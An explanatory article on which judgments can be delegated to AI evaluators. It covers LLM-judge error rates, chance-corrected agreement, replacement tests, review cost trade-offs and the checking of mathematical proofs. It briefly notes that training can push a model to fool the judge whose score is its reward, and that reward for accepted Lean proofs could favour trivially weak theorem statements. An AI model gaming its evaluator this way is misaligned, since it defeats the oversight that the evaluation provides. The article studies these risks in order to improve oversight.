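# Which judgments can safely be delegated to AI evaluators, and which cannot

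## What does it mean to delegate a judgment to an AI evaluator?

People delegate a judgment to an AI evaluator when they use its verdict where they would otherwise have used a person's. An AI evaluator is an AI model that judges an output, usually one from another AI model. Its verdict may be a score, a ranking, or a pass or fail. Most evaluators are large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and researchers also call them AI judges, LLM judges or autograders. They mark exam answers, review code, check proofs and label text as safe or unsafe.

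The practice took its present form when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could replace people in comparing chatbots' answers. On MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert in 85% of the comparisons that neither called a tie, while two human experts agreed with each other in 81%. The experts were mostly graduate students, and the study largely did not address safety.

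Evaluators now routinely label outputs for safety. They also grade the work of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, but less reliably. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well leading models check agents' research and coding work against detailed criteria, and found substantial noise in even the advanced models' verdicts.

### How an evaluator works

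Someone first writes a prompt with instructions on what the model should judge and how. The prompt includes the item to be judged and often a standard to judge it against, such as a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points) or a reference answer (a correct solution). The model then generates text, and a program extracts the verdict from it.

Zheng and colleagues had a model compare two answers. Their prompt told it to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, explain itself briefly, and finish with a letter for the better answer or for a tie. They also had GPT-4 score single answers from 1 to 10, and in some trials they added a reference answer. In mathematics, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary prompt, but in 3 of 20 when the prompt contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately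 beforehand.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, as its main judge. The judge receives the task, the reference solution and the solution to be marked, with no sign of who or what wrote it. Of the rubric's 100 points, 90 go to the steps that German law students learn to follow: pose the legal question, define the rule, apply it to the facts, and state the result. The judge returns its marks in a fixed format that software can read. *BenGER* also checks those marks against several human graders on part of the material, runs the same judge three times to see whether its marks change, and tries five other models in its place.

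Such checks matter because small choices in the set-up change the verdicts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a test in which ten models judged an AI's answers to 600 very hard exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. That is less impressive than it sounds, because they only had to see whether two answers matched, and because the researchers took most of the "right" verdicts from a majority vote of the same judges. With a bare prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked as correct, compared with 52.4% with a long, detailed prompt, though accuracy was much the same. Changing the model shifted this share even more. People therefore delegate to a particular combination of model, prompt and scale, and changing any of these creates a different evaluator that they need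 to test again.

### What evaluators do, and why people use them

One large use of AI evaluators is in training, where developers turn an evaluator's scores into a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The new model therefore learns to behave in ways the evaluator scores highly. Evaluators can also pick the best of several draft answers or guide a revision, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that both uses consistently improved responses. It also found that finer-grained ratings often improved training without consistently making the evaluator more accurate, which suggests that accuracy on a test set is only a partial guide to usefulness in training.

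Evaluators also grade models' answers on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and governments use to compare models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated grading, often by an LLM, as "increasingly central" to this work. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Before a new model is released, testers also collect its responses to dangerous requests and have an evaluator label each one.

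GitHub, which hosts code for software developers, includes an AI reviewer in its Copilot assistant. When a programmer proposes a change to shared code (a pull request), Copilot can read the change and comment on it, usually in less than 30 seconds.

That speed explains much of the appeal. Zheng and colleagues turned to GPT-4 because human evaluation was slow and expensive. Their 58 labellers produced about 3,000 votes. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit research organisation RAND, compared ways of building an evaluator on four sets of material, including school essays, biology questions and responses to harmful requests. In several cases, an evaluator with one plain rubric matched or beat human graders while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. However, the human graders were a small pilot group without expert training,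 which is a low standard for biology, and the researchers advise anyone building such a test to check the evaluator against specialists before relying on it.

### Four levels of authority

How much a verdict can do is a separate question from how good it is. An evaluator can hold one of four levels of authority:

- Advise: Copilot comments on a code change, and a person decides whether to accept it.
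- Reject: an evaluator throws out draft answers that fail a safety check, and people review whatever remains.
- Approve: an evaluator's sign-off counts as one of the approvals that a code change needs.
- Decide: an evaluator's score goes straight into a model's training, and nobody reviews it or hears an appeal.

An organisation can move between levels by changing a setting, as GitHub's Copilot shows. Until recently, according to GitHub, Copilot always left a comment, which neither counted as an approval nor blocked a change. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can now let Copilot's approval count towards the number a project requires. The option is off by default. Administrators can set it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single project, and within a project they can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A team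 could let it approve changes to the help pages but keep the payment code for human reviewers. Like a human reviewer's approval, Copilot's lapses if a programmer adds changes afterwards.

Other organisations deliberately stay at the lowest level of delegation. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot's reviews do not replace human code review, security review or testing, and do not change who is responsible for the quality of the code.

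Delegation is a matter of degree. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a series of decisions about who does a task, which also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. The paper describes a range from routine outsourcing to agents with full autonomy. How much is delegated depends on the evaluator's level of authority, the share of items it handles alone, and how easily people can take the task back. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, says teams should record every delegation, assign it a tier, and be able to return the work to a person without friction or stigma. Its reason is that organisations under pressure to produce tend to ratchet delegation upward.

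The formal level of delegation can also understate the real one. When human labellers disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Presumably some had overlooked something and others were merely deferring, but the figures don't show how many did each. A reviewer who always follows the evaluator's advice has in effect given it the power to approve, and the temptation to do so grows as AI systems write more code than people have time to read.

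### Measuring an evaluator's errors

An evaluator's verdict is right or wrong relative to a ground truth, which may be a known answer, whether a program runs, or the considered judgment of experts. The evaluator can make two kinds of error. It can pass a bad item, which is a false acceptance, or fail a good one, which is a false rejection. The false acceptance rate is the share of bad items it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of good items it fails.

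Two AI evaluators can be equally accurate but make different kinds of errors. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) edited records of AI agents at work so that 16 violated the rules and 16 complied with them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the violations and wrongly flagged 1 compliant record, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 violations and wrongly flagged 4 compliant records. Each judged 26 of the 32 records correctly, but a safety team would choose Gemini and a team worried about needless alarms would choose Claude. The contrast is real, though the sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much.

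Plain agreement is even less informative when problems are rare. Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find 50 unsafe. A judge that calls everything safe agrees with them 95% of the time but misses every unsafe output. A judge that catches 40 of the 50 unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 60 of the 950 safe ones agrees with them only 93% of the time.

| | Judge that calls everything safe | Judge that catches 40 of 50 |
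|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 95% | 93% |
| False acceptance rate | 100% (50 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) |
| False rejection rate | 0% (0 of 950) | 6.3% (60 of 950) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.5 |

On agreement alone, the useless judge wins. Chance-corrected agreement puts this right by removing what luck alone would produce. The best-known measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

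Chance agreement is the agreement two judges would reach if each assigned labels at random, keeping its own proportions of "safe" and "unsafe". The judge that calls everything safe uses that label 100% of the time and people use it 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95. Observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0. The working judge labels 900 of 1,000 cases safe, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. Its observed agreement is 0.93, so kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for more than two judges or a graded scale.

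Kappa still treats a false acceptance and a false rejection alike, so anyone deciding how much authority to give a judge also needs both error rates. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of the share of bad items caught and the share of good items passed. That average is 50% for the judge that calls everything safe, the same as for a coin flip, and about 87% for the one that catches 40 of 50 bad items.

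Correcting for chance also lowers the scores of current evaluators. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 AI judges through the same tests in March and April 2026. Judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time on MT-Bench had a kappa near 0.48. Chance accounts for only part of that drop, because the 85% leaves out every pair that people called a tie. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time. If chance agreement is one third, the kappas are roughly 0.49 and 0.45. A middling kappa on questions of preference may therefore reflect how often people differ as much as how well the machine judges.

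The same tests show steep improvement on questions with objectively right or wrong answers. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 such items, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a kappa of 0.309, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had 0.875. Some judges still favoured answers because of their position, a bias that can make a judge consistently wrong. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, gave almost the same verdicts on every run, yet it favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time when each pair appeared in both orders.

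### What "safely" means

A judgment is safe to delegate when errors are rare enough for the stakes, someone would notice them, and the evaluator has the standing to decide.

What counts as "rare enough" depends on how much harm the errors do. The judge that catches 40 of the 50 unsafe outputs in every 1,000 lets 10 through. A company might accept that if "unsafe" means a rude tone in a shopping assistant, but 10 is far too many if it means working instructions for a poison. At a million outputs a day, the same rates would let 10,000 through. The judge's level of authority also matters, because a false acceptance does more damage when no person looks at the item afterwards.

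Errors that nobody notices accumulate, and measured error rates go out of date. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, to check the evaluator against human judgments on a representative sample, and to continue periodic human review. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI judge explicitly checked it against people. One remedy is an audit sample, a random selection of verdicts that people examine in depth. It has to include items the evaluator passed, because a team that checks only rejected items will never find a false acceptance.

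Standing is the right to decide for others, and an AI evaluator doesn't gain it by being accurate. A statistical test of whether the evaluator can replace a human judge provides evidence about how often it errs, but doesn't settle who is accountable to the person being judged. A software company can give Copilot standing to approve the company's code, because the company owns the code and bears most of the consequences. But a verdict on whether a political post is hateful, or whether a student fails the year, binds people who never agreed to the delegation and who may want reasons from someone accountable for those reasons.

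## What makes a judgment safe to delegate?

An evaluator's error rate, the chance that someone catches its errors, and its standing to decide all depend on the task. Before testing any evaluator, a team can ask five questions about the task itself:

- Is there a ground truth that someone can check?
- Can someone write down the criterion in advance?
- How much does an error cost, and can anyone undo it?
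- Would anyone notice the error?
- Does whatever produced the item gain by fooling the judge?

Checking whether a program compiles scores well on all of these criteria, while judging whether a chatbot replied kindly to a grieving user scores poorly on most of them, even if the reply is only three lines long. How hard a judgment is for a person is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to delegate.

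### Where delegation goes wrong

Ground truth matters because it lets people count errors directly. But most judgments of quality have no answer key, so researchers compare the evaluator with people, who may disagree among themselves. *BenGER*, the German law benchmark, cites an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest marks for a single answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. When graders disagree this much, any mark, whether from a person or a machine, can only be roughly right.

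A written criterion covers only what its writer foresaw. *BenGER*'s judge had a reference solution and a detailed rubric but still differed from the human graders, mostly over presentation and over answers that reached their result by a different route from the reference solution. Such grading is most clearly unfair to a student who finds a sound argument the examiner didn't think of.

An error does less harm if it can be reversed. Someone can restore a draft the day after an evaluator wrongly rejects it, but nobody can make patients' medical records private again after an evaluator wrongly approves their release.

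Some errors are also noticed quickly, as when a bad code change crashes a website, while others sit unseen in a dataset for years. A common precaution is to ask several AI judges and take the majority verdict, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, ran panels of 5 to 17 AI judges on five benchmarks, and the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. They warn that models with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason, so even a unanimous verdict may be wrong.

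Their remedy is to estimate, without an answer key, which verdicts are suspect. They look at how uncertain the panel was, how far each judge's answer was from what the other judges' answers predicted, and, where they had the data, how much the verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers or changed the rubric. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 23% of the panel's verdicts were wrong overall, but only 6% of those in the least suspect half were. On Chatbot Arena, where the "right" answer is whichever one a person preferred, the error rate was 34% overall and still 20% in the least suspect half. A team that sent the more suspect half to people would therefore still miss many errors in judging which answer people prefer.

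An item's producer may also be trying to get past the judge. Students and spammers do this, and training can push an AI model to do it when the judge's score is its reward. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) included LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary pairs and 0.58 on pairs designed to mislead the judge, and Google's Gemini 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but an error rate measured on ordinary items is still weak evidence of how a judge will do on items optimised against it. The judge may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend.

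### Measurement, understanding and small steps

Mitts (2026) distinguishes measurement from understanding and names four characteristics of a task that bear on whether an AI should evaluate it: criterion specifiability, context dependence, psychological representativeness and evaluative reflexivity. Criterion specifiability is how fully someone can state the standard beforehand. Context dependence is how much the right verdict changes with the setting. For example, a joke that suits a wedding speech would be cruel in a letter of dismissal. The other two terms are less clear. Psychological representativeness may refer to whether a judge has to grasp how people would experience the item, and evaluative reflexivity to whether judging changes the standard, as when a prize jury works out what it values by arguing over the entries.

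The obvious objection is that an evaluation can be broken into small steps that an AI can do. We can ask a model whether an essay has a thesis, whether each paragraph supports the thesis and whether the quotations are accurate, then add up the answers, without ever asking whether the essay is good. *BenGER* uses a similar method, with ten dimensions marked separately, and does fairly well. Its judge's total marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the human reviewers' marks, where 1 would be a perfect match. The reviewers differed from each other by about 24 points out of 100 on a typical solution.

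But splitting a judgment up does not guarantee that every part is easy, though it can show which parts are hard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared six models with human annotators (people who label data) on the separate parts of three tasks. In images of skin lesions, the models could stand in for people on colour, such as counting the colours present, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In judging emotional support for queer teenagers, every model did well enough on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects. The failures tended to involve emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

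Even if an AI can do every step, the list of steps may be incomplete, so a good but unexpected legal argument can lose marks. Someone also has to decide how much each step counts, and that decision is part of the judgment. Still, the objection shows that a team can delegate the steps an evaluator does well and keep the others, which is better than accepting or refusing the whole task.

### Testing whether an AI can replace a person

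Calderon and colleagues also provide a way to check whether an evaluator is good enough on a particular task. A score such as 80% agreement doesn't settle that, because nobody knows what a competent person would have scored. Their alternative annotator test therefore measures people and the AI by the same standard. It needs at least three people and, as a rule, 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled:

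1. Set one person aside. On each item, see how well that person's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the AI's label matches them.
2. Count the share of items on which the AI matches the group at least as well as the absent person does, and the share on which the person matches it at least as well as the AI. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a cost allowance, written ε (epsilon), from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The AI beats that person if its share is higher than the reduced figure by more than chance would explain.
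4. Repeat the comparison with each person set aside in turn, and correct for having run several statistical tests.
5. Work out the winning rate, the share of people whom the AI beats. The AI passes if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

The condition in the third step is:

AI's share > person's share − ε

Suppose that Anna is one of three people who label 100 items. The AI matches the other two people's labels better than Anna does on 15 items, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. The AI therefore does at least as well as Anna on 80% of items, and she does at least as well as the AI on 85%. The test subtracts an allowance from Anna's share to set the share the AI has to beat. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI has to beat 65%, and a result as good as 80% would arise by luck less than 1% of the time. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 75%, and 100 items are too few to rule out luck. The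 labels are the same in both cases, so whether the AI beats Anna depends only on the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the people are trusted experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. The allowance largely determined the results in their data. Nearly every model passed nearly everywhere when it was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The rule gives the AI the most slack when it is compared with experts, who are often expensive because mistakes in their field are serious. Calderon and colleagues do say that the seriousness of mistakes can justify a different allowance, and that people working in high-stakes fields can set the bar for the winning rate above 0.5. A hospital should probably use both a smaller allowance and a higher bar.

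On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the replacement test with some prompting method. The exception was MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time. High agreement and a failed replacement test can therefore occur on the same material, though the models and samples differed.

The test's result also depends on the human annotators. An AI can pass by outperforming careless ones, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed with one another.

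### A pass on one kind of item may not carry over

*BenGER* ran this test on 45 solutions to legal problems, written by people working alone, people using AI, or AI models alone. Three of five reviewers graded each solution without knowing its origin, and the person who had written the problem graded it too. *BenGER* treated the problem-writer's grade as the standard and checked whether the AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, came as close to it as each reviewer did, with an allowance of 0.2.

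The judge had a winning rate of 0.60 on human-written solutions, so it beat three of the five reviewers and passed, but its winning rate on AI-written solutions was 0.00. The winning rate also dropped for each of the five substitute judges, which came from several companies.

Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 solutions, far short of the recommended 50 to 100, and a test with so little data can fail a competent judge. The researchers' 95% confidence interval for the judge's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95, nearly the whole scale. So the 0.60 and the 0.00 are both weak evidence about whether the judge can replace a reviewer. The fall from 0.60 to 0.00 is more credible, because all six judges showed a fall and the judge's correlation with the reviewers' average mark also dropped, from 0.76 to 0.64.

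One possible reason is that an AI-written answer may be fluent enough to sound complete without applying each element of a rule to the facts. Bavaresco and colleagues saw the same pattern on a much larger scale in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets and more than 70,000 items with human judgments. All the models they analysed agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text. This is a serious problem for anyone who validates an evaluator on old human work and then uses it on AI output.

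JUDGE-BENCH also shows that a model's agreement with people depends heavily on the property it judges. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.78 on recipes but only 0.22 on conversations with a chatbot that plays a persona. Models did worst on toxicity and safety, where GPT-4o's kappa on one set of conversations was −0.24, worse than chance. This was partly because models often refused to answer or gave an explanation instead of a verdict, and JUDGE-BENCH replaced those replies with random ones.

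On graded scales, every model also agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. If that is right, a team that checks an evaluator against crowd workers will overestimate how well it judges expert work.

These results come from 2024 models, but the variation persists in newer ones. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two GPT-5.6 models, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. It revises the original replacement test, which some of the same researchers worked on, so that the same people no longer have to label every item. The new test takes three human labels for an item, replaces one with the AI's, and checks whether the three labels agree less. By default, the AI passes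 if disagreement rises by no more than about 10%.

Judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, or 95 when each judge used whichever prompt suited it best. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. But whether a judge passed depended mostly on the task. Every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews, and with the standard prompt none passed on persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. Disagreement among people can't explain the failures on loneliness, because people agreed with each other almost perfectly there (an alpha of 0.90). Replacing one person's label with any judge's cut agreement to 0.61 or less.

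Where an answer key exists, the new test seems to work. People labelled one set of images with 94% accuracy on average. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Without an answer key, a pass shows only that the AI judges similarly to a particular group of people. Omar and colleagues note that their test can't detect mistakes the AI shares with those people, and that a pass means little when people barely agree, since a judge answering at random can pass once human agreement falls below 0.1.

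A pass can also hide disagreement between groups of raters. On one set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. When they tested 13 groups separately, by age, education, gender and race, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, passed with every group, but the other three models failed with Latinx raters.

### What a missed fault has to cost before a person is worth paying for

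Even an evaluator that makes more mistakes than a person may be the better choice, because it is so much cheaper. A simple formula gives the total cost of reviewing one item:

cost per item = price of a review + (share of items with a fault × share of faults missed × cost of a missed fault)

Suppose that 2% of items are faulty. An AI review costs $0.05 and misses 20% of faults, and a human review costs $5 and misses 10%. If each missed fault costs L dollars, the expected cost per item is 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.20 × L = 0.05 + 0.004L for AI review and 5 + 0.02 × 0.10 × L = 5 + 0.002L for human review. The two are equal when 0.002L = 4.95, so L = $2,475. Below that figure, AI review is cheaper overall, even though it misses twice as many faults.

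The table also includes using both the AI and a person, and passing an item only if neither finds a fault. We assume that they make mistakes independently, so together they miss 20% of 10%, or 2%, of faults.

| Cost of a missed fault | AI alone | Person alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2.05 | $6.00 | $5.25 |
| $2,475 | $9.95 | $9.95 | $6.04 |
| $10,000 | $40.05 | $25.00 | $9.05 |

On these figures, the cheapest option is the AI alone when a missed fault costs less than about $1,390 and both together when it costs more, so a person alone is never cheapest. This holds only if the person's errors and the AI's are independent. If the AI misses everything the person misses, adding it to the person's review costs five cents and catches nothing extra.

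The break-even point also changes a lot with the inputs. It drops from $2,475 to $495 if 10% of items are faulty, and rises to $49,500 if only 0.1% are. If the AI misses no more faults than the person does, there is no break-even point, and the AI is cheaper whatever a fault costs.

Teams rarely know these inputs well. At a fault rate of 2%, an audit of 1,000 items turns up about 20 faults. If the AI missed 4 of them, its measured miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. If it is 44%, the person is worth paying for once a missed fault costs about $730, but if it is 6%, the AI is better than the person.

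The formula also leaves out false rejections. If the AI wrongly flags 5% of good items and each flag takes $20 of someone's time to clear up, the average cost per item rises by about $0.98, and the break-even point falls to about $1,985. That figure assumes the person never raises a false alarm.

More seriously, the formula uses only averages. It treats a thousand separate $2,475 losses as equal to one loss of about $2.5 million, but a company that could absorb the small losses may not survive the large one. Human reviewers tend to make scattered mistakes, whereas one AI evaluator working on every item can make the same mistake on all of them in a single night. If the harm is irreversible, such as a death, there may be no sensible value for L.

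The formula also takes the fault rate and the miss rate as fixed, but both change if the producer learns what the evaluator overlooks, because faults then shift toward the kinds the evaluator misses. L grows with the time it takes someone to notice a fault, so a team that stops checking increases the loss from each fault without seeing any change in its figures. The formula also doesn't cover legitimacy, the evaluator's standing to decide.

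## Can AI evaluators decide whether mathematics is correct?

How much mathematical checking AI evaluators can take over depends on the form of the work, even though mathematics looks like the easiest subject to delegate because a proof is either valid or not and mathematicians mostly agree on which. A final answer, a proof in a formal language and a proof in ordinary prose each need a different kind of check, and only the check of a prose proof relies on the evaluator's own judgment.

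### Final answers

If a problem has one final answer and someone has supplied the correct one, the evaluator only has to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing. An ordinary program can often do this, for instance by checking that 0.5 equals 1/2. An AI evaluator helps when the answer is inside a paragraph or takes an unusual form. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were 96.5% accurate at this sort of matching.

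With an answer key, a judge can catch mistakes it could never have found alone. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects research-level problems with checkable answers. One concerns a group of symmetries (the Coxeter group of type D8) and has the answer 11,504. An AI's solution correctly reduced the problem to counting certain subsets of the group, but then confused those subsets with a different kind of object and answered 170. Finding that mistake in the argument takes a specialist, but a judge with the answer key only has to compare 170 with 11,504.

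AI judges did much worse without the answer key. Son and colleagues gave them nine AI solutions to each problem, four of them correct, and the judges ranked a correct one first in 61% to 72% of cases, compared with 44% for a random choice. The judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and were not the strongest available. Son and colleagues got better results by giving each solution to a model as a worked example and measuring how well the model then solved related problems with known answers. For the largest of OpenAI's open models, this raised the figure from 67% to 76%.

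An answer key covers only the final answer, and it may contain errors. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that a solution can reach the right answer despite logical gaps and unjustified claims. Many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare with a key.

### Formal proofs

A formal proof uses a language so precise that a computer can check every step. The best-known such language today is Lean, and checking a theorem in it works as follows:

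1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof, often with commands that search for missing steps automatically.
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks that every step obeys the rules of Lean's logic and that the chain ends at the stated theorem.

Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the kernel rejects a bad step whether it came from a professor, a careless student or an AI trying to cheat. Nobody has to trust the search commands in the second step either, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

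People have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for specialists to read closely, and they can run the same proof through a second, independently written checker. People also need to look at what the proof assumes, because Lean lets a writer add an assumption without proving it and accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A single command lists every assumption behind a finished theorem, so this check takes seconds.

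### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel checks the statement that someone wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to formalise the twin prime conjecture, an unsolved problem about pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. It says that such pairs never run out:

- **Intended:** for every number n, there is a prime p such that p is greater than n *and* p + 2 is prime.
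- **Written:** for every number n, there is a prime p such that *if* p is greater than n, *then* p + 2 is prime.

The written version has a trivial proof, because p = 3 works for every n. If n is less than 3, then p + 2 is 5, which is prime. If n is 3 or more, the condition "3 is greater than n" is false, and in logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is true. The kernel would correctly accept this proof because the written statement is true, but proving that statement does nothing to prove the conjecture.

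Definitions can cause the same trouble. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A formula that looks right on paper may therefore mean something else in Lean.

Someone who understands the mathematics has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, since a statement of a few lines can have a proof thousands of lines long. An AI evaluator can help by translating the statement back into prose or testing it on small cases. The risk of a wrong statement is greatest when one AI writes both the statement and the proof, because a statement that is accidentally too weak is easier to prove. Training that rewards accepted proofs would favour such statements, so a person should settle the statement before the AI starts on the proof.

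AI evaluators are still unreliable judges of mathematical code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) compared AI and human evaluations of solvers' code, written in Lean or computer algebra systems. The evaluations agreed 54.2% of the time, and 63.3% when the AI followed a set evaluation procedure. Checking whether code runs is easy, so much of the disagreement was probably about whether the code established what the solver claimed.

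### Proofs in prose

Most mathematicians and students write their proofs in prose, which no kernel can check. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI judges grade such proofs at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five AI models each attempted 272 problems from ten subjects, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral coursework, spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Where possible, two experts graded each problem and a third settled any disagreement. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs.

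A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. A passing proof could leave out a small edge case but could not contain a logical error.

| Grader | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Share of its passes that experts failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 27% |

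The last column, and the false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama, follow from the other figures by arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but partly because its errors cancelled out. It passed many bad proofs and failed a fair number of good ones. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best judge overall, still passed 38% of the proofs that experts had failed, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed about three-quarters of them.

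The judges are probably better than their test results suggest, for two reasons. They had to give a score before writing any justification, which left some of them little room to work through the argument. Many of the flawed proofs were also nearly correct, and experts had scored them at 0.75, so some of the false acceptances were disagreements about how serious a mistake was.

The errors varied by subject. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, Llama's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts'. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high, depending on the subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts, who accepted standard steps that the solver had not written out.

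Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, though GPT-5.2 Pro did not. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second, stricter rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, the correlation between its scores and the experts' barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67.

A rubric can also mislead a judge if the statement to be proved is false. The correct response is then to refute it, but the rubric may give no points for a refutation, so a judge that follows the rubric closely could penalise the correct answer. In Lean, a solver could prove that the statement was false, and the kernel would accept the proof.

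AI judges can also be too harsh on students. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Ribeiro (2026) had teaching assistants and an AI grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric item for solution quality 87% of the time, but the AI matched the graduate assistants only 67% of the time. On the last part, which depended on the earlier ones, it matched them in a third of cases. The AI often found the same mistakes as the assistants but treated them as more serious, and it penalised students for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip.

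The study tested OpenAI's o3-mini, an old, small model, on one question in one course. But the model's errors resemble those in complex analysis. Judges may be both too lenient and too harsh because they give too much weight to whether an argument looks complete. They would then reward a proof that looks complete but has a hidden gap, and mark down a terse proof that is sound.

### Grading Olympiad proofs

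Ospanov and colleagues tested AI graders on 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs for the six problems from the 2025 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They created the flawed versions by planting errors such as logical gaps, misapplied theorems and calculation mistakes in correct proofs. Two experts marked each proof out of 7.

The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for graded scales that penalizes disagreements by the square of the difference between two marks. Agreement between the experts was 0.76. The 20 models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model scored 0.53.

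The direction of the errors again depended on the set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were on average more than a point too high when it had the marking scheme and about half a point too low when it didn't.

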